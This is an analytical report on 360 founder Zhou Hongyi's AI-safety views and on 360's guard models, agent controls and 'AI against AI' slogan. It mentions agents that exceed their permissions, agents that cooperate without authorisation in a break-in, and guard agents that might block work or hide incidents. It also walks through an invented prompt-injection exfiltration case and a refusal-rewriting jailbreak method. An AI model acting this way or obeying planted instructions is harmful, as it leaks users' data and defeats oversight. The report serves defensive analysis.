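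This example is more about permissions than morality. An agent with unrestricted permissions will sometimes try to access a database it shouldn't. Zhou called keeping OpenClaw inside a company more frightening than a computer virus. He had a commercial interest in saying so, since he was also explaining why 360's competing agent product, Nami Work, doesn't use OpenClaw's architecture. The risk may be real, but his account doesn't show that Nami Work would have behaved better in the same test.

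### Certain to happen, but how bad?

Whether loss of control is certain depends on what the phrase means. When researchers at Tsinghua University compiled *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025), a glossary of AI risks, they found no established definition of the phrase as applied to AI in Chinese writing. They distinguish a system failing to follow its rules or its owner's wishes from people losing the ability to operate and manage it.

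Zhou is almost certainly right in the first sense, because small risks add up across many tasks just as they do across the steps of one long task. If an agent breaks a limit once in 10,000 independent tasks on average, the chance of at least one violation in 100,000 tasks is more than 99.99 percent. A large company could quickly run that many tasks. But the calculation is the same whether the violation is a deleted file or an attack on a power station, so we can't use it to estimate how much harm to expect.

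The second sense is much stricter. According to 联合早报, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term full loss of control only for cases where regaining control of a system would be extremely difficult or impossible. The report concluded in February that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to cause this. According to The Korea Times, it also found early signs of some of those abilities and called the risk unusually ambiguous.

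The July break-in happened after that report and is a reason to revise it, but it didn't meet the report's definition. OpenAI says it then isolated the models, suspended some training and strengthened its monitoring. METR did not assess whether those measures work. To stay out of human control, a system would have to keep operating for a long time, hide what it was doing and prevent people from stopping it. To threaten human survival, it would have to cause much wider damage.

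In the October interview, Zhou said that loss of control probably would not have very serious results today. He called uncertainty the greatest danger, and said that if self-improvement proves powerful and AI surpasses the best hackers, many of today's stories could become real in two or three years.

Zhou's position is more moderate than his headlines suggest. He does not predict extinction. His reasoning supports expecting frequent small failures and an unknown chance of a large one, so the word "certain" is misleading on its own. By contrast, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, warned that AI might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

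### Do American laboratories exaggerate?

Zhou suspects that American companies are using their safety incidents as publicity. In his account, Chinese open models gained users, and American companies responded to the pressure by talking about self-improvement and AGI, then by competing to show how dangerous their models were. He joked that any company that can't report its model going out of control is now embarrassed to call it AGI. He accused the industry of pressing the accelerator while shouting for the brakes.

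Zhou also sees a political purpose. In his view, strict regulation would stop newcomers from catching up, much as nuclear powers promote non-proliferation once they have their own weapons. He thinks it might also persuade Washington to tighten sanctions on China and slow its open models.

Zhou believes loss of control is a real danger, even if many details are less mysterious than the companies make them sound. He said some people in China regard AI safety as a "Star Wars 2.0", an American trick to make China waste its effort, and he finds this view one-sided.

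The Hugging Face case is a poor example of exaggeration. Another company suffered the break-in, outside investigators examined it, and OpenAI had to suspend some of its training. OpenAI might still enjoy the attention, but it didn't invent the event. Zhou's suspicion may fit other announcements better. He said Google seemed to have produced its incident itself, but he gave no evidence.

Zhou is more convincing about motives. Zhu Youping, a researcher at China's State Information Center, makes a similar argument in 香港01's *Anthropic聯手OpenAI呼籲放慢AI發展？*, attributing the American calls to slow down to both real anxiety and commercial calculation. Large companies can pay for outside audits and continuous monitoring that small ones may not be able to afford, so high safety standards can protect the leaders from competition. Zhu isn't a neutral judge either, since he works for a government body and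 praises China's approach, but his point about cost is still valid.

Zhu also gives a reason to doubt that companies are hypocritical when they call for a slowdown while speeding up their own work. If one company slows down alone, its competitors may pass it, so it could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. The American companies may still be insincere, but their continued work doesn't prove it.

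In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), 苏若林 and 贾开 warn that the nuclear comparison hides basic differences between the technologies and reduces world politics to a contest between two powers. Nuclear weapons need scarce material that inspectors can track, whereas anyone can copy a published model. This makes AI harder to restrict, which supports Zhou's argument that controls may fail, but it also makes the spread of dangerous models harder to reverse.

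The charge also fits 360 to a considerable extent, since the company promotes agents as the future of business and sells protection from them. Zhou told 钛媒体 that 360 had chosen agent platforms and AI security as its battlefields, and he took the labs' interest in hacking as a sign that security companies are technically a little better than ordinary software firms. His claims that people cannot resist automated attacks and that OpenClaw is worse than a virus are at least as dramatic as the announcements he mocks.

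Unlike the American executives, who asked for a slower pace, Zhou wants better safeguards while development continues. His position is more consistent than theirs because he isn't calling for a slowdown that he refuses to make himself. But it commits him to the view that safeguards can keep up with agents he expects to evolve beyond human understanding.

### What he asks of governments

Zhou has brought proposals on AI to the CPPCC, the national advisory body he belongs to, each spring from 2024 to 2026. In March 2024, he wanted China to draft security standards for large models and evaluate the models to prevent others from misusing them. In a China Daily interview reprinted on 360's user forum, he warned that realistic fakes could be used for fraud or even to sabotage a country's political and security systems. He also told another outlet that China should address model safety early to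 avoid restrictions in future international competition.

In 2025 Zhou put more emphasis on freedom for companies. He asked for tolerance of some errors and for policies to support leading firms that combine security and AI, according to Global Times. In Tianjin that May, he asked for common technical standards and clear boundaries within which companies could experiment without excessive regulation, 古 reports.

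Zhou's 2026 proposals dealt more with building things. He wanted a national plan for inference computing, the computing power models use to answer requests or run agents rather than for training. He told 马俊 that the plan should include regional clusters close to industry, and he asked for support for Chinese chips designed for inference. He also urged faster adoption of AI that supervises AI.

By October Zhou was putting much of his hope in open models, which he said were absolutely certain to win. He expects organisations to run "sovereign" models on their own equipment, first in countries in China's Belt and Road programme and then in American institutions. Eventually, he expects such models to run in homes, robots and cars. Since China lacks computing power, he suggested using American chips for training during a transition and Chinese chips for inference.

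None of these proposals sets a level of danger at which a developer would have to stop. This is a serious gap, given that Zhou thinks AI may soon evolve faster than people can understand it. Standards and evaluations could fill the gap, but only if models that failed them were barred from use.

Zhou's enthusiasm for open models is also hard to reconcile with his own argument. If the danger is that attack skill can be copied, publishing a capable model makes copying easier. Zhou mentions the American fear that a petty criminal could attack with an open model, but he treats it mainly as a talking point. Zhu answers that outsiders can test open models and find their weaknesses. That is true and valuable, but users can also remove a published model's safeguards, and its developer can't recall the copies. Whether openness makes people safer depends on how capable the model is at attack, which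 Zhou doesn't address.

His programme is close to official policy. At Wuzhen in November 2026, Premier Li Qiang asked the world to keep people in control of intelligent machines and praised open-source innovation. The next day 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, announced a voluntary code for agents. 联合早报's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) reports that the code calls for monitoring, automatic cut-offs when an agent behaves abnormally, and final human control over important matters. The article names only six of the organisations, not including 360, so it is unclear whether 360 signed.

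Zhang Hongjiang would go further than Zhou on international cooperation. He told the Singapore forum that nobody could rely on countries or companies to restrain themselves, and that they needed an international way to put safety above competition. Zhou chairs an international committee on AI, so he is well placed to work on such cooperation, but in October he spoke about the United States mostly as a rival.

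### Is it self-interest?

360 stands to gain from nearly everything Zhou proposes. Safety standards create customers for security companies. Support for firms that combine AI and security would go to companies like his. Tolerance for errors protects developers, and more computing power for agents helps anyone who sells them. Open models help 360 because its search engine already depends heavily on models built by others.

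360 also needs a new source of security business. 钛媒体's *周鸿祎一小时密集输出* (2026) opens with Zhou's June 2026 remark that model developers would mercilessly wipe out traditional security vendors. If he believes that, he has a strong reason to convince customers that AI itself needs guarding and that model developers can't do it alone.

Zhou has something to sell, but he can still be right. People who have spent twenty years fighting hackers are likely both to notice a new kind of attack and to sell a defence against it. Zhang, who has no 360 product to promote, and METR and Redwood, which examined a real case, reported findings that support much of Zhou's account of goal-driven agents. Zhou also says that severe results are unlikely today and that the incidents in the news are partly hype, which he probably wouldn't tell customers if he only wanted to frighten them.

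The independent support for Zhou's diagnosis doesn't extend to his remedy. He told 钛媒体 that only another group of AIs can fight an AI that is out of control. At the September forum, He Ruimin, the Singapore government's chief AI officer, proposed several imperfect layers of protection, including user training, limited permissions, monitoring and cooperation between countries. AI can help with monitoring, but a company can restrict an agent's permissions without buying a second model to watch it. Zhou accepts that such limits are useful, but 360 earns more if customers need a lot of protection beyond them.

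Zhou would gain more credibility from a proposal that placed a burden on 360 than from another warning. His 2024 request for safety evaluations could become such a proposal if independent testers examined 360's own agents under the same rules as everyone else's and published the failures.

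## What has 360 meant by "using AI against AI"?

360 has used the slogan for three ideas: defenders need AI because attackers have it, one model can police another, and AI agents can monitor other agents. These ideas need different evidence, but 360's speeches often mix them.

### A controllable model for business

The earliest version, "safe, trustworthy, controllable and easy to use", did not involve an AI opponent. Zhou used the phrase in his June 2023 speech in Qufu to recommend specialised models, and 經濟通 reports that his intended customers included governments and cities as well as businesses. Ma (2023) reports in *Building secure, trusted AI* that Zhou had both safety and practical objections to public models: they put data at risk, produced content that people couldn't trust, knew too little about particular industries and made costs hard to control.

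The message wasn't unique to 360, as *AliCloud, Baidu, and 360 Bosses ‘See Eye to Eye’* (Lv and Liu, 2023) reports that the heads of Baidu and of Alibaba's cloud business spoke on the same theme at the same forum. Zhou posted a photo of the three of them with the words "We three pals see eye to eye". A week later he told a Beijing conference that the real opportunity for language models was the enterprise market, according to *Founder of Chinese internet security company 360 sees real opportunity* (Gao, 2023).

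360 at first promoted Zhinao mainly on features other than safety. According to 环球网, Zhou admitted at the end of May 2023 that it differed little from other models, and named its training data and its link to 360's search engine as its two strengths. Two weeks later he said that 360's core innovation was "digital humans", or computer-generated characters, and presented one of himself. *360 upped ante in AI large language model* (Ma, 2023) covers that launch.

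360 released the first version of its security large model in August 2023. By October, Zhou had four principles for AI ("safe, good, credible and controllable") and a product to go with them, which Sina calls the "360 big model security butler" in English. The product included a small model for supervising a large one, an early form of models governing models. As a reason for businesses to buy it, Zhou said that a model specialised for one industry inherits the safety problems of the general model underneath it. This is sensible, because further training on a firm's documents won't necessarily remove old faults.

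360 then marketed the two models together. A promotional article that 环球网 carried in March 2024, credited to the news site China.com.cn, calls Zhinao "natively secure" and says the security model is built on it and trained on data from nearly 20 years of fighting attacks and viruses. The headline ranks 360 first in its industry and calls it the only company with AI in real use. The ranking comes from the consultancy CCID, which compared eight Chinese security firms, but the article gives no test scores. The "only" claim is hard to believe, because six days later one of the eight, Qi An Xin, put a new version of its own security model on general sale, according to 奇安信 (2024), the company's in-house magazine.

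### From hostile hackers to unruly agents

On 31 July 2024, Zhou said companies had to use AI against attackers who use AI, because traditional methods were inadequate. *360 Group invest in cybersecurity large models* (Ma, 2024) reports that 360's security model had six parts, for jobs such as detecting attacks, tracing them and finding flaws in code. Customers who bought 360's standard products would get the model free, so AI became a reason to buy or keep the company's existing software.

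By then, Zhinao was no longer the main attraction for ordinary users. 钛媒体's *360宣布将智谱AI等15家大模型内置进360“AI助手* (2024) reports that 360 built models from 15 other developers into its "AI assistant" that summer. Sun's *Founder of 360 Group Advocates for Open Access to AI Models* (2024) reports that Zhou defended charging for general models by the token because they cost so much to run.

In March 2025 Zhou applied the slogan to protecting customers' own AI. Government offices and companies were adopting DeepSeek and other Chinese models, and he told Global Times that this required "using AI to secure AI". He proposed security models to protect a customer's underlying model, knowledge base and agents.

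The wording changed again in Tianjin that May, to "models restraining models" (以模制模). 360 now usually writes it with a different character that sounds the same, as "models governing models" (以模治模). 古 names government, energy, finance and education as industries already using 360's security model. The article first describes the phrase as using that model to solve the security problems of large models, but then defines it as making digital defence in general more intelligent. A model that speeds up the reading of network alerts would fit the second definition, but it would not stop a chatbot from giving bad advice. By contrast, *大模型安全研究报告* (Alibaba Cloud and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2024) treats the security of models and the use of models for security work as separate subjects.

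Gu's article also says the security model draws on 30 billion yuan of technology investment over ten years. Much of that money must have paid for other things, since the model was less than two years old.

By the CPPCC session of March 2026, the phrase had become "AI against AI". Zhou told 马俊 that it addressed three problems: security work that still relied on fixed rules and manual review, agents built for hacking, and faults in AI itself. The slogan now covered nearly everything 360 sells to protect computers. In early June, 360 used it in a notice promoting its annual conference, where it promised solutions for government and corporate customers, AI companies and the security industry. 环球网 published the notice as *ISC.AI 2026定档6月24日* (2026).

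Zhou launched Tulongfeng and Yitianzhen at the conference and also cited a national purpose. The Decoder quotes him as saying that China needs an "equivalent strategic deterrent capability" to match Mythos. Deterrence can conflict with defence. If China reports a flaw and the maker fixes it, nobody can use it as a threat, but if China keeps the flaw secret as a weapon, its own computers may stay exposed to anyone else who finds it.

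360's customers had changed too. The company formed an alliance with Chinese makers of chips, operating systems, databases and other basic technology, and offered to search critical infrastructure for flaws free of charge. In *第一时间解读:360公司推出针对Claude Mythos的回应性产品,引发在华企业非对称AI风险*, an analysis for the research firm Gartner, Chen, Zhao and Yu (2026) warn that only select domestic partners can use the tool. Companies outside the alliance therefore can't use the tool that Zhou says they need against the attacks he predicts.

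The September 2026 version of "using AI against AI" combined the search for vulnerabilities, automated network defence and the control of agents. According to Securities Times, Zhou called on 2 September for agents that people could audit, interrupt and block. Days later he presented the same programme at a public-security forum in Lianyungang. China's Ministry of Public Security supports the forum, which drew delegates from 139 countries, regions and international organisations. 财经网's *周鸿祎亮相全球公共安全合作论坛* (2026) covers the speech, with a disclaimer identifying the text as company publicity.

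According to that article, 360 was the first to propose models governing models. 360 may have coined the phrase, but the idea was common early on. In November 2023, 刘扬 and 李炫旻 found products at the Wuzhen exhibition that promised to secure models by "defeating magic with magic" (*数据投喂泄露隐私，算法生成虚假信息*). A manager from the oil company Sinopec used the same metaphor at Qi An Xin's conference in June 2024, according to 奇安信. In October 2026, 钛媒体 wrote that 360 had worked on AI against AI for four years. If that means four full years, the work began before ChatGPT came out and ten months before 360's first security model.

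### Do defenders need AI because attackers have it?

This part of the slogan has the most support outside 360. *How large language models are reshaping the cybersecurity landscape* (2024), a set of security conference slides, argues, as 360 does, that AI makes attacks easier and lets defenders do far more. Qi An Xin warned in 2024 about falling behind in this race, though like 360 it had a model to sell.

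Zhou's best argument is about patches, updates that repair flaws but also show attackers what was wrong with the old version. In his June speech, reproduced in 新浪网's *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文* (2026), he imagined a patch released in the morning, an AI that works out the flaw by noon, and attacks that begin the same evening. A company that takes three weeks to install the patch would be open to attack during that time.

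The company needs to install patches faster, and an AI model helps only if finding or testing them causes the delay. Chen and colleagues advise companies in China to shorten repair times, keep checking which systems are exposed and isolate local equipment. These companies could do much of this with ordinary tools.

Some attacks that use AI have simple remedies. Ma mentions criminals in Hong Kong who faked a finance chief on a video call and persuaded an employee to transfer HK$200 million. The employee discovered the fraud by checking with head office, and the same check before the payment would have prevented it. According to 钛媒体, Zhou said in June 2026 that many break-ins rely on weak passwords and on tricking people. He proposes using an agent to search for weak passwords, but a company can also refuse to accept them.

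To show that its AI improves defence, 360 could give two similar teams the same simulated attacks, one team with the security model and one without, and compare how many intrusions each caught, how long it took and how many false alarms it raised. Qi An Xin publishes figures of this kind, whereas 360's March 2024 publicity relied on a ranking. Qi An Xin claims that its product assesses alerts more than 60 times as efficiently as people, with about half their rate of false alarms, though these are its own numbers.

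Gartner's *预测2024:人工智能与网络安全* (2024) found that attempts to fully automate complex security work had rarely succeeded, and recommended AI that helps staff over AI that only automates tasks. Models have improved enormously since then, so the finding is a reason to test Yitianzhen rather than dismiss it.

### Can one model police another?

A guard model is much better suited to blocking forbidden content than to deciding what is true. A model can sometimes check work it couldn't have done itself, so a small model that writes poor essays may still recognise a request for help with fraud. But it can't tell whether a court ruling is real unless it knows the ruling or can look it up. Zhou doesn't make this distinction. In September 2026 he wanted AI to ensure that models were safe, their content reliable and their results trustworthy.

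Buyers need to know how much harmful material the guard lets through and how many harmless requests it blocks. For example, a guard might catch 95 percent of malicious requests and wrongly block 1 percent of harmless ones. If one request in a thousand is malicious, then out of a million requests it will stop 950 malicious ones, miss 50, and block 9,990 harmless ones. About nine in ten of the requests it blocks will be harmless. Advertising only the 95 percent catch rate leaves out the error rate that most customers will notice.

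The test should also include attackers who know about the guard and can keep rewording a request until it gets through. If 360 writes all the questions and trains the guard on similar ones, a bank can't judge from a high score how well the guard will handle requests from other people. The two models may also miss the same things if they learned from similar data.

### Can agents watch agents?

Zhou's newest claim is the hardest to support. In October 2026 he proposed that a company with thousands of agents add a team of agents as "guards", so that people could observe the other agents, stop them and shut down their sandboxes at any time.

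Using AI against AI fits awkwardly with Zhou's warnings about goal-driven models, because an AI guard is also a model with a goal. If its goal is to keep the number of incidents low, it might block useful work or fail to report trouble. Agents can also cooperate without permission, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in, so a guard might not always act in its owner's interest.

A reasonable answer to this is to give the guard very little power. If it can read records and press a stop button but can't change files or send messages outside, its mistakes will do less damage. But then much of the safety comes from limited permissions, a long-standing idea in computer security.

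360's own experience suggests the same. In June 2026, Zhou said the company had spent half a year on a "security lobster", a safer version of OpenClaw, which is nicknamed "the lobster" in China. 360 wanted to stop such agents from deleting files and damaging machines, but it concluded that nobody could predict what an agent with an open-ended goal would do. 钛媒体 reports that 360 turned to more manageable agents like Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It now runs them in separate virtual machines and strictly limits the tools they can use. The conference notice from the start of June had still advertised a 360 "security lobster" as a practical success.

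360 gave its customers similar advice in March, in a guide to OpenClaw with the motto "control first, efficiency second". 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】360集團發布OpenClaw安全部署指南，提出「先可控、再提效」原則* (2026) lists the guide's recommendations. Small teams should run agents in isolated containers with as few permissions as possible and encrypt their keys. Large organisations should check all traffic in and out, divide powers among staff and keep records of what agents do. This advice is good and nearly all conventional, so it is odd that Zhou said in October that the traditional approach to network security no longer works.

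To justify guard agents, 360 would have to show that they add protection beyond these measures. It could plant misbehaving agents in a realistic office network, including some built to deceive the guards, and count how many the guards stopped before they did any damage. Repeating the trial with the same permissions and records but no guards would show how much protection the guards added.

### "Both security and AI"

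The slogan suits a company that claims to know both AI and security. Hu Zhenquan made that claim in a speech in November 2025. He said a supplier needs a deep understanding of AI, practical experience with AI products, a record in security, and a lot of training data about AI security, and that 360 was one of the few companies with all four. 环球网's report of the speech quotes nobody outside 360.

Zhou's low opinion of what other security firms know about AI is open to doubt, because the ranking 360 advertised in 2024 compared eight firms that all had security models. A firm can build a product on another company's model without understanding it, but 360 would still need to show that its rivals know less.

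His other premise, that AI developers have too little practice with attacks, has held up less well. In June 2026 Zhou told his own conference that Anthropic had set out to make Mythos better at writing and understanding code, and that the model then became able to find vulnerabilities and write attacks. By his account, a model developer became a leader in 360's field without two decades of fighting hackers.

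360's claim to know AI also needs qualifying. It has trained its own models, which many security firms have not, but Zhou told 钛媒体 in October that the company would not compete on foundation models, so it will often have to guard models that others trained. That work can teach it a lot about how agents fail in a customer's office, but less about why a model behaves as it does or how to train it differently.

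Security experience carries over to the software around a model. 360 reported finding nearly 40 vulnerabilities in such software with the help of its security model, including some in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. Some were errors in handling memory or web requests, of kinds that security researchers have known for decades. Others came partly from the nature of language models.

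Two habits of security engineers are also useful for AI. They expect an intruder to get in eventually, so they try to limit what one stolen account can do, and the same precaution limits what one misguided agent can do. They also attack their own systems to find weak points, and someone who has spent years looking for ways past a bank's login page will probably be good at finding ways to manipulate its chatbot.

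Security experience helps least with repair. A programmer who finds a flaw in ordinary code can usually change a particular line and run a test to confirm that the fix works. No single line of code makes a model flatter users or invent sources. Its developer can retrain it, but that may alter other behaviour, and the fault may return when someone words the question differently. Antivirus software can often recognise a known virus by a fixed pattern, but people can phrase a harmful request in endless ways.

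Somebody also has to decide what counts as good behaviour. People disagree about how a model should answer a question on medicine or politics, whereas a stolen password is plainly a failure. *多视角看大模型安全及实践* (2024), a Chinese journal article on making large models safe, divides the practical work into building tests, aligning the model's values and securing the online service. 360's long history is most useful for securing the service. For testing and alignment, it has to rely on what it has learned about AI since 2023, as its competitors do.

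Zhou partly concedes this. He said in June that most people misunderstand agents because they treat them as software, when an agent is "a new species". If he is right, twenty years of protecting software is a weaker qualification than Hu suggests.

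## How do 360's products for supervising AI work?

360 sells a guard that checks what goes into and comes out of a language model, and it builds access controls into the software around the model. It has explained the guard fairly clearly but has only outlined the access controls. It doesn't appear to have published error rates for either.

### A bodyguard and a suit of armour

This division comes from 360's 《大模型安全白皮书》 ("White Paper on Large Model Security"), which Hu Zhenquan released at Wuzhen on 8 November 2025. 环球网 reports that he compared the guard to a bodyguard who stands outside the model and reacts to threats as they arise, and the built-in controls to armour. 360 puts these controls in a company's knowledge base, the platform where the company builds and runs its agents, and the program its staff use to reach those agents. *Security of large models crucial to bolster AI application*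 (Fan, 2025) reports that Hu recommended these products for government, finance and manufacturing.

A customer can add a bodyguard to almost any model, including one it downloaded for free. Armour is harder to add because someone has to write it into the knowledge base or the agent platform. If 360 offers armour only in its own products, as Hu's description suggests, a bank that runs its agents on another company's platform can buy only the bodyguard.

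360 called its guard a "security butler" in 2023 and used at least two more names for it in 2025. Qi An Xin sells a guard under 大模型卫士, the same Chinese name that Hu used at Wuzhen, so a buyer who reads about a test should check which company's product it covers.

In September 2025 Hu told a conference in Kunming that the guard combined four agents, according to 环球网. One monitors a model's output, and another tries to stop attackers from hijacking a customer's agents or making them exceed their permissions. The other two look for software flaws and assess risks in advance. 360 and China Telecom's Yunnan branch were using the guard in a new platform for companies that offer AI services across China's borders. Hu called content safety the "lifeline" of that business.

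### Following one request

The clearest account of the guard is in a white paper on AI safety that China Unicom's research institute wrote in July 2025 with 360 and ten other organisations. The paper briefly describes each company's products, including 360's guard under the name Zhidun (智盾, "smart shield").

Zhidun labels each user message and sorts it by risk. It refuses "red line" questions, sends sensitive ones to a separate model that writes a safe reply, and passes harmless ones to the main model. It then checks the main model's answers and cuts off any that break a rule.

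The separate model for sensitive questions is a good idea. A student who asks about drug addiction for an essay can get a careful answer instead of a refusal, so wrongly labeling a question as sensitive does less harm. Cutting off an answer is less reliable, because the user may already have read the harmful part if the words appear on the screen as the model produces them.

Agents need more than these two checks. Suppose a bank employee asks an agent to summarise a supplier's offer and email the summary to a colleague. The supplier's file contains a hidden instruction for any AI system that reads it to send the bank's price limit to an outside address. This example is invented, and its later stages follow ordinary security practice because 360 has described its own methods only in general terms.

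- **Input check.** The employee's request is harmless, so the guard correctly lets it through.
- **Retrieval.** The agent opens the supplier's file, and the hidden instruction reaches the model after the input check is over. 360's description of Zhidun mentions checks on users' messages and on the model's answers, but none on documents. Controls in the knowledge base can help here. If the software gives the agent only files that this employee may read, and she has no access to the price limit, the attack fails.
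- **The model's answer.** If she does have access, the model may write the summary and also a short, polite email containing the price limit.
- **Output check.** The email contains no forbidden content, so a guard that looks for such content has little reason to stop it.
- **Tool permission.** Before the email leaves, the software checks whether the agent may write to outside addresses. A simple rule against this stops the theft. The hidden line can't talk its way past the rule, because the rule is ordinary code and doesn't interpret language.
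- **Logging.** A record of what the agent opened and tried to send lets staff trace the attack to the supplier's file.
- **Human stop.** Someone who notices the problem in time can halt the agent before the email goes out.

In this case the access controls provide nearly all the protection, and the guard adds very little. The guard would matter much more if the employee had asked for help with fraud. Customers who only want a chatbot may therefore get most of what they need from the bodyguard, while those who run agents depend on the armour, which 360 has disclosed less about.

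Hidden instructions can also reach an agent through its tools. The agent reads a description of each tool to learn what the tool does, and the joint white paper warns that attackers can alter these descriptions. A company should therefore check a tool before installing it and again whenever the supplier changes it.

The published description of Zhidun includes no fact-checking feature. Hu said in September that the content agent could identify false information, but 环球网's report of his speech doesn't describe how.

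Chinese content rules also shape what the guard has to block. The joint paper's list of risky content includes pornography, violence, terrorism, drugs and discrimination, but also political positions and religious beliefs that might cause controversy. Much of a Chinese guard's work is therefore legal compliance, which a company needs to stay in business. But a guard that blocks banned subjects well may still fail to stop an agent from deleting the wrong database.

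### What is inside the security large model?

Neither the joint paper's description of Zhidun nor 环球网's report of the September speech names the model that the guard uses. The phrase "models governing models" suggests that it is 360's security large model, but reading network alerts and judging a chatbot's answers are different tasks, so 360 may well use a different model for each.

According to Ma, the six parts of the security model detect attacks and handle other jobs such as knowledge management and data protection. They could be six separately trained models or one model with six sets of instructions. A customer would want to know which, because a single model could have the same weakness in all six jobs.

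The consultancy CCID, whose ranking 360 advertised, describes Chinese security models in general as having three layers. 环球网 reports that the bottom layer consists of data, computing power and algorithms. The middle layer adds an understanding of security tasks to a general model, and the top layer combines these abilities into applications.

Developers usually create the middle layer by further training a general model on material from the field. For a security model, this could include attack records, malicious code, and alerts that analysts have marked as real or false. According to 古, 360 drew on its experts' experience as well as its 20 years of data. A model can learn from that experience only if somebody has turned it into examples, and 360 hasn't said how many examples it used or how it checked them. A model trained on old data can also misjudge new attacks.

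According to the joint paper, further training can make a model easier to manipulate and, if done badly, more likely to hallucinate. Because 360 put its name to that warning, it could reasonably publish results from the same tests on its security model before and after the extra training.

360 has revealed more about how its researchers use the model. To find the nearly 40 flaws in software for running language models, 360 used its security model to review the code of several open-source projects and assess the risks, and researchers combined the model's analysis with an audit. For a later study with Tsinghua University on agents, 360 used a "security agent" that combines code analysis with 360's own library of patterns.

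This division of labour is sensible because a model can read a lot of code quickly, and a person can then test whether a suspected flaw is real. But the total of nearly 40 doesn't show how much the model contributed. To show that, 360 would need to report how many possible flaws the model flagged, how many of those were real, and how many flaws people found that the model had missed.

360 also hasn't disclosed several basic facts, including the model's size and which version of Zhinao it is built on. The company may have replaced Zhinao altogether, since Zhou now says it won't compete on foundation models. Knowing a model's size and false alarm rate would help attackers very little, although a firm can have good reasons to hide details that would be useful to them.

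### Why a second guard may add little

The hypothetical guard from the previous section catches 95 percent of attacks and wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless requests. In a million requests, it missed 50 attacks and raised 10,940 alarms, most of them false. A person who spent one minute on each alarm would need about 182 hours to check them all, or more than four working weeks.

The same guard can look much better in a test. If a company tests it on 100 attacks and 100 harmless requests, it will produce about 95 correct alarms and one false one, so 99 percent of its alarms will be real. This share is higher because attacks are half the requests in the test instead of one in a thousand. Buyers therefore need a realistic estimate of how often attacks occur, as well as the guard's error rates.

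How much a second guard helps depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. If it also catches 95 percent of attacks, and its mistakes are independent of the first guard's, it will catch all but two or three of the 50 that got through. But if both guards were trained on similar examples, and 40 of the 50 attacks use a disguise that neither can detect, the second guard will catch at most the other ten.

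The second guard will also raise false alarms of its own. If either guard can block a request and their errors are unrelated, the number of harmless requests blocked will almost double, to about 19,900. If the company instead blocked a request only when both guards flagged it, false alarms would fall to about 100, but the guards would stop only about 900 of the 1,000 attacks. Shared errors would also make the drop in false alarms smaller, because both guards would often flag the same harmless request.

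Zhidun's check on answers is more useful than a second check on the question would be, because it examines different text. An attacker can disguise a request for bomb-making instructions as part of a play, but the answer may still contain a recognisable recipe. The output check also has blind spots, because an attacker can ask for the answer in code or in a rare language.

Attackers also search deliberately for blind spots. The joint paper describes one attack on models that display their reasoning. The attacker provokes a refusal, studies the model's stated reasoning, and rewrites it so that the forbidden request appears to comply with the rules. A guard that stops 95 percent of known attacks may stop far fewer after a month of such attempts. 360 could reduce the problem by keeping explanations of refusals short, but honest users would then find it harder to understand why the guard blocked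 them.

A company gets more from a second layer that works differently, such as the rule against writing to outside addresses. The rule doesn't help when the thief works inside the company, but it doesn't have the same weaknesses as the guards.

### Keeping agents under control

The powers Zhou wants people to have over a company's agents all depend on practical details.

A company can only observe the agents it knows about. 环球网's *360发布AI Agent攻防演练指南 攻击面防护向智能体延伸*, which covers 360's 2026 guide to practice attacks on agents, cites a survey by the research firm IDC that found unauthorised, unregistered "shadow agents" in the working systems of about 64 percent of companies. Departments often install them as browser extensions or office assistants without telling the security staff. The figure helps 360's business, since it sells a system for managing agents, but the problem is familiar because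 employees have long installed software without asking.

The guide recommends listing the agents first, then looking for flaws, checking the add-on "skills" that extend what an agent can do, monitoring the agents and fixing what goes wrong. Starting with a list makes sense because a security product can't protect an agent that nobody has connected to it. The guide also warns that an attacker may move from an agent to its tools and then to the business systems behind them.

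A sandbox limits only the damage an agent can do to things outside it. An agent that handles customers' complaints needs the complaints, some customer records and a way to reply. The company has to give it access to each of these from inside the sandbox, and an attacker can use the same access. Sandboxing therefore works best when a company gives each agent a narrow job. Using one agent to read the complaints and another to send approved replies is safer than using a single agent that can do everything.

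Shutdown also has to work when an agent has gone wrong. The stop control and the logs should be on a system the agent can't change, or a misguided agent might disable them while carrying out its task. The company has to decide what happens to unfinished work too. Stopping an agent halfway through a batch of payments could leave some suppliers paid twice and others not at all, unless the software records each payment as it happens.

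Zhou's reason for not basing Nami Work (纳米Work, also translated as Nano Work) on OpenClaw mostly concerns the program that surrounds the model. He told 钛媒体 that OpenClaw was a toy a programmer had made for himself and lacked a "harness" to control it.

A language model can only produce text. When it "opens a file", it writes a request to do so, and an ordinary program called the harness carries it out. The harness can also refuse a request, limit the model to reading one folder, or ask a person before deleting anything. The harness is a good place for safety rules because they hold even if an attacker has fooled the model.

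Zhou is right that the design of this program matters, but how strict a harness is depends on the tools it allows. If one permitted tool can run any command on the computer, the agent can use it to do almost everything the other rules forbid. To judge whether Nami Work is safer than OpenClaw, a customer would need its list of tools, the limits on each one, and the results of the same attacks on both programs. Zhou gave none of these in the interview.

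His argument also counts against 360's own "security lobster" of March 2026, built on OpenClaw. TechSpot describes it as a tool to rein in OpenClaw. But Vonng's *360 Shipped Its Wildcard TLS Private Key Inside a Public Installer*, an engineer's account, calls it a client for installing OpenClaw with one click. By June, 360 had turned to agents with tighter limits.

### Who has checked?

360 also sells Zhijian (智鉴), a platform that tests other people's AI systems. According to the joint paper, it identifies programs used to run models, such as Ray and Ollama, and checks them for flaws. In July 2025 it could recognise more than 30 kinds of service, run more than 70 checks to confirm a flaw, and compare a project's components with a list of over 500 known vulnerabilities.

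This is useful, because even a good guard can't protect a model if an intruder can take over the server the model runs on. All these numbers are for conventional software, though. 360 says Zhijian also tests agents, but gives no comparable figure for how often the tests make an agent misbehave.

No independent test of 360's guard, Zhidun, seems to be public. Baidu and Qi An Xin also describe their own systems in the joint paper without giving error rates. China has organisations that could run such a test. Zhejiang University's testing platform, for example, has evaluated 16 large models for the country's internet regulator, according to the same paper. The university could run the same questions through a model with and without Zhidun, include attacks 360 had never seen, and publish how many attacks and harmless requests the guard blocked.

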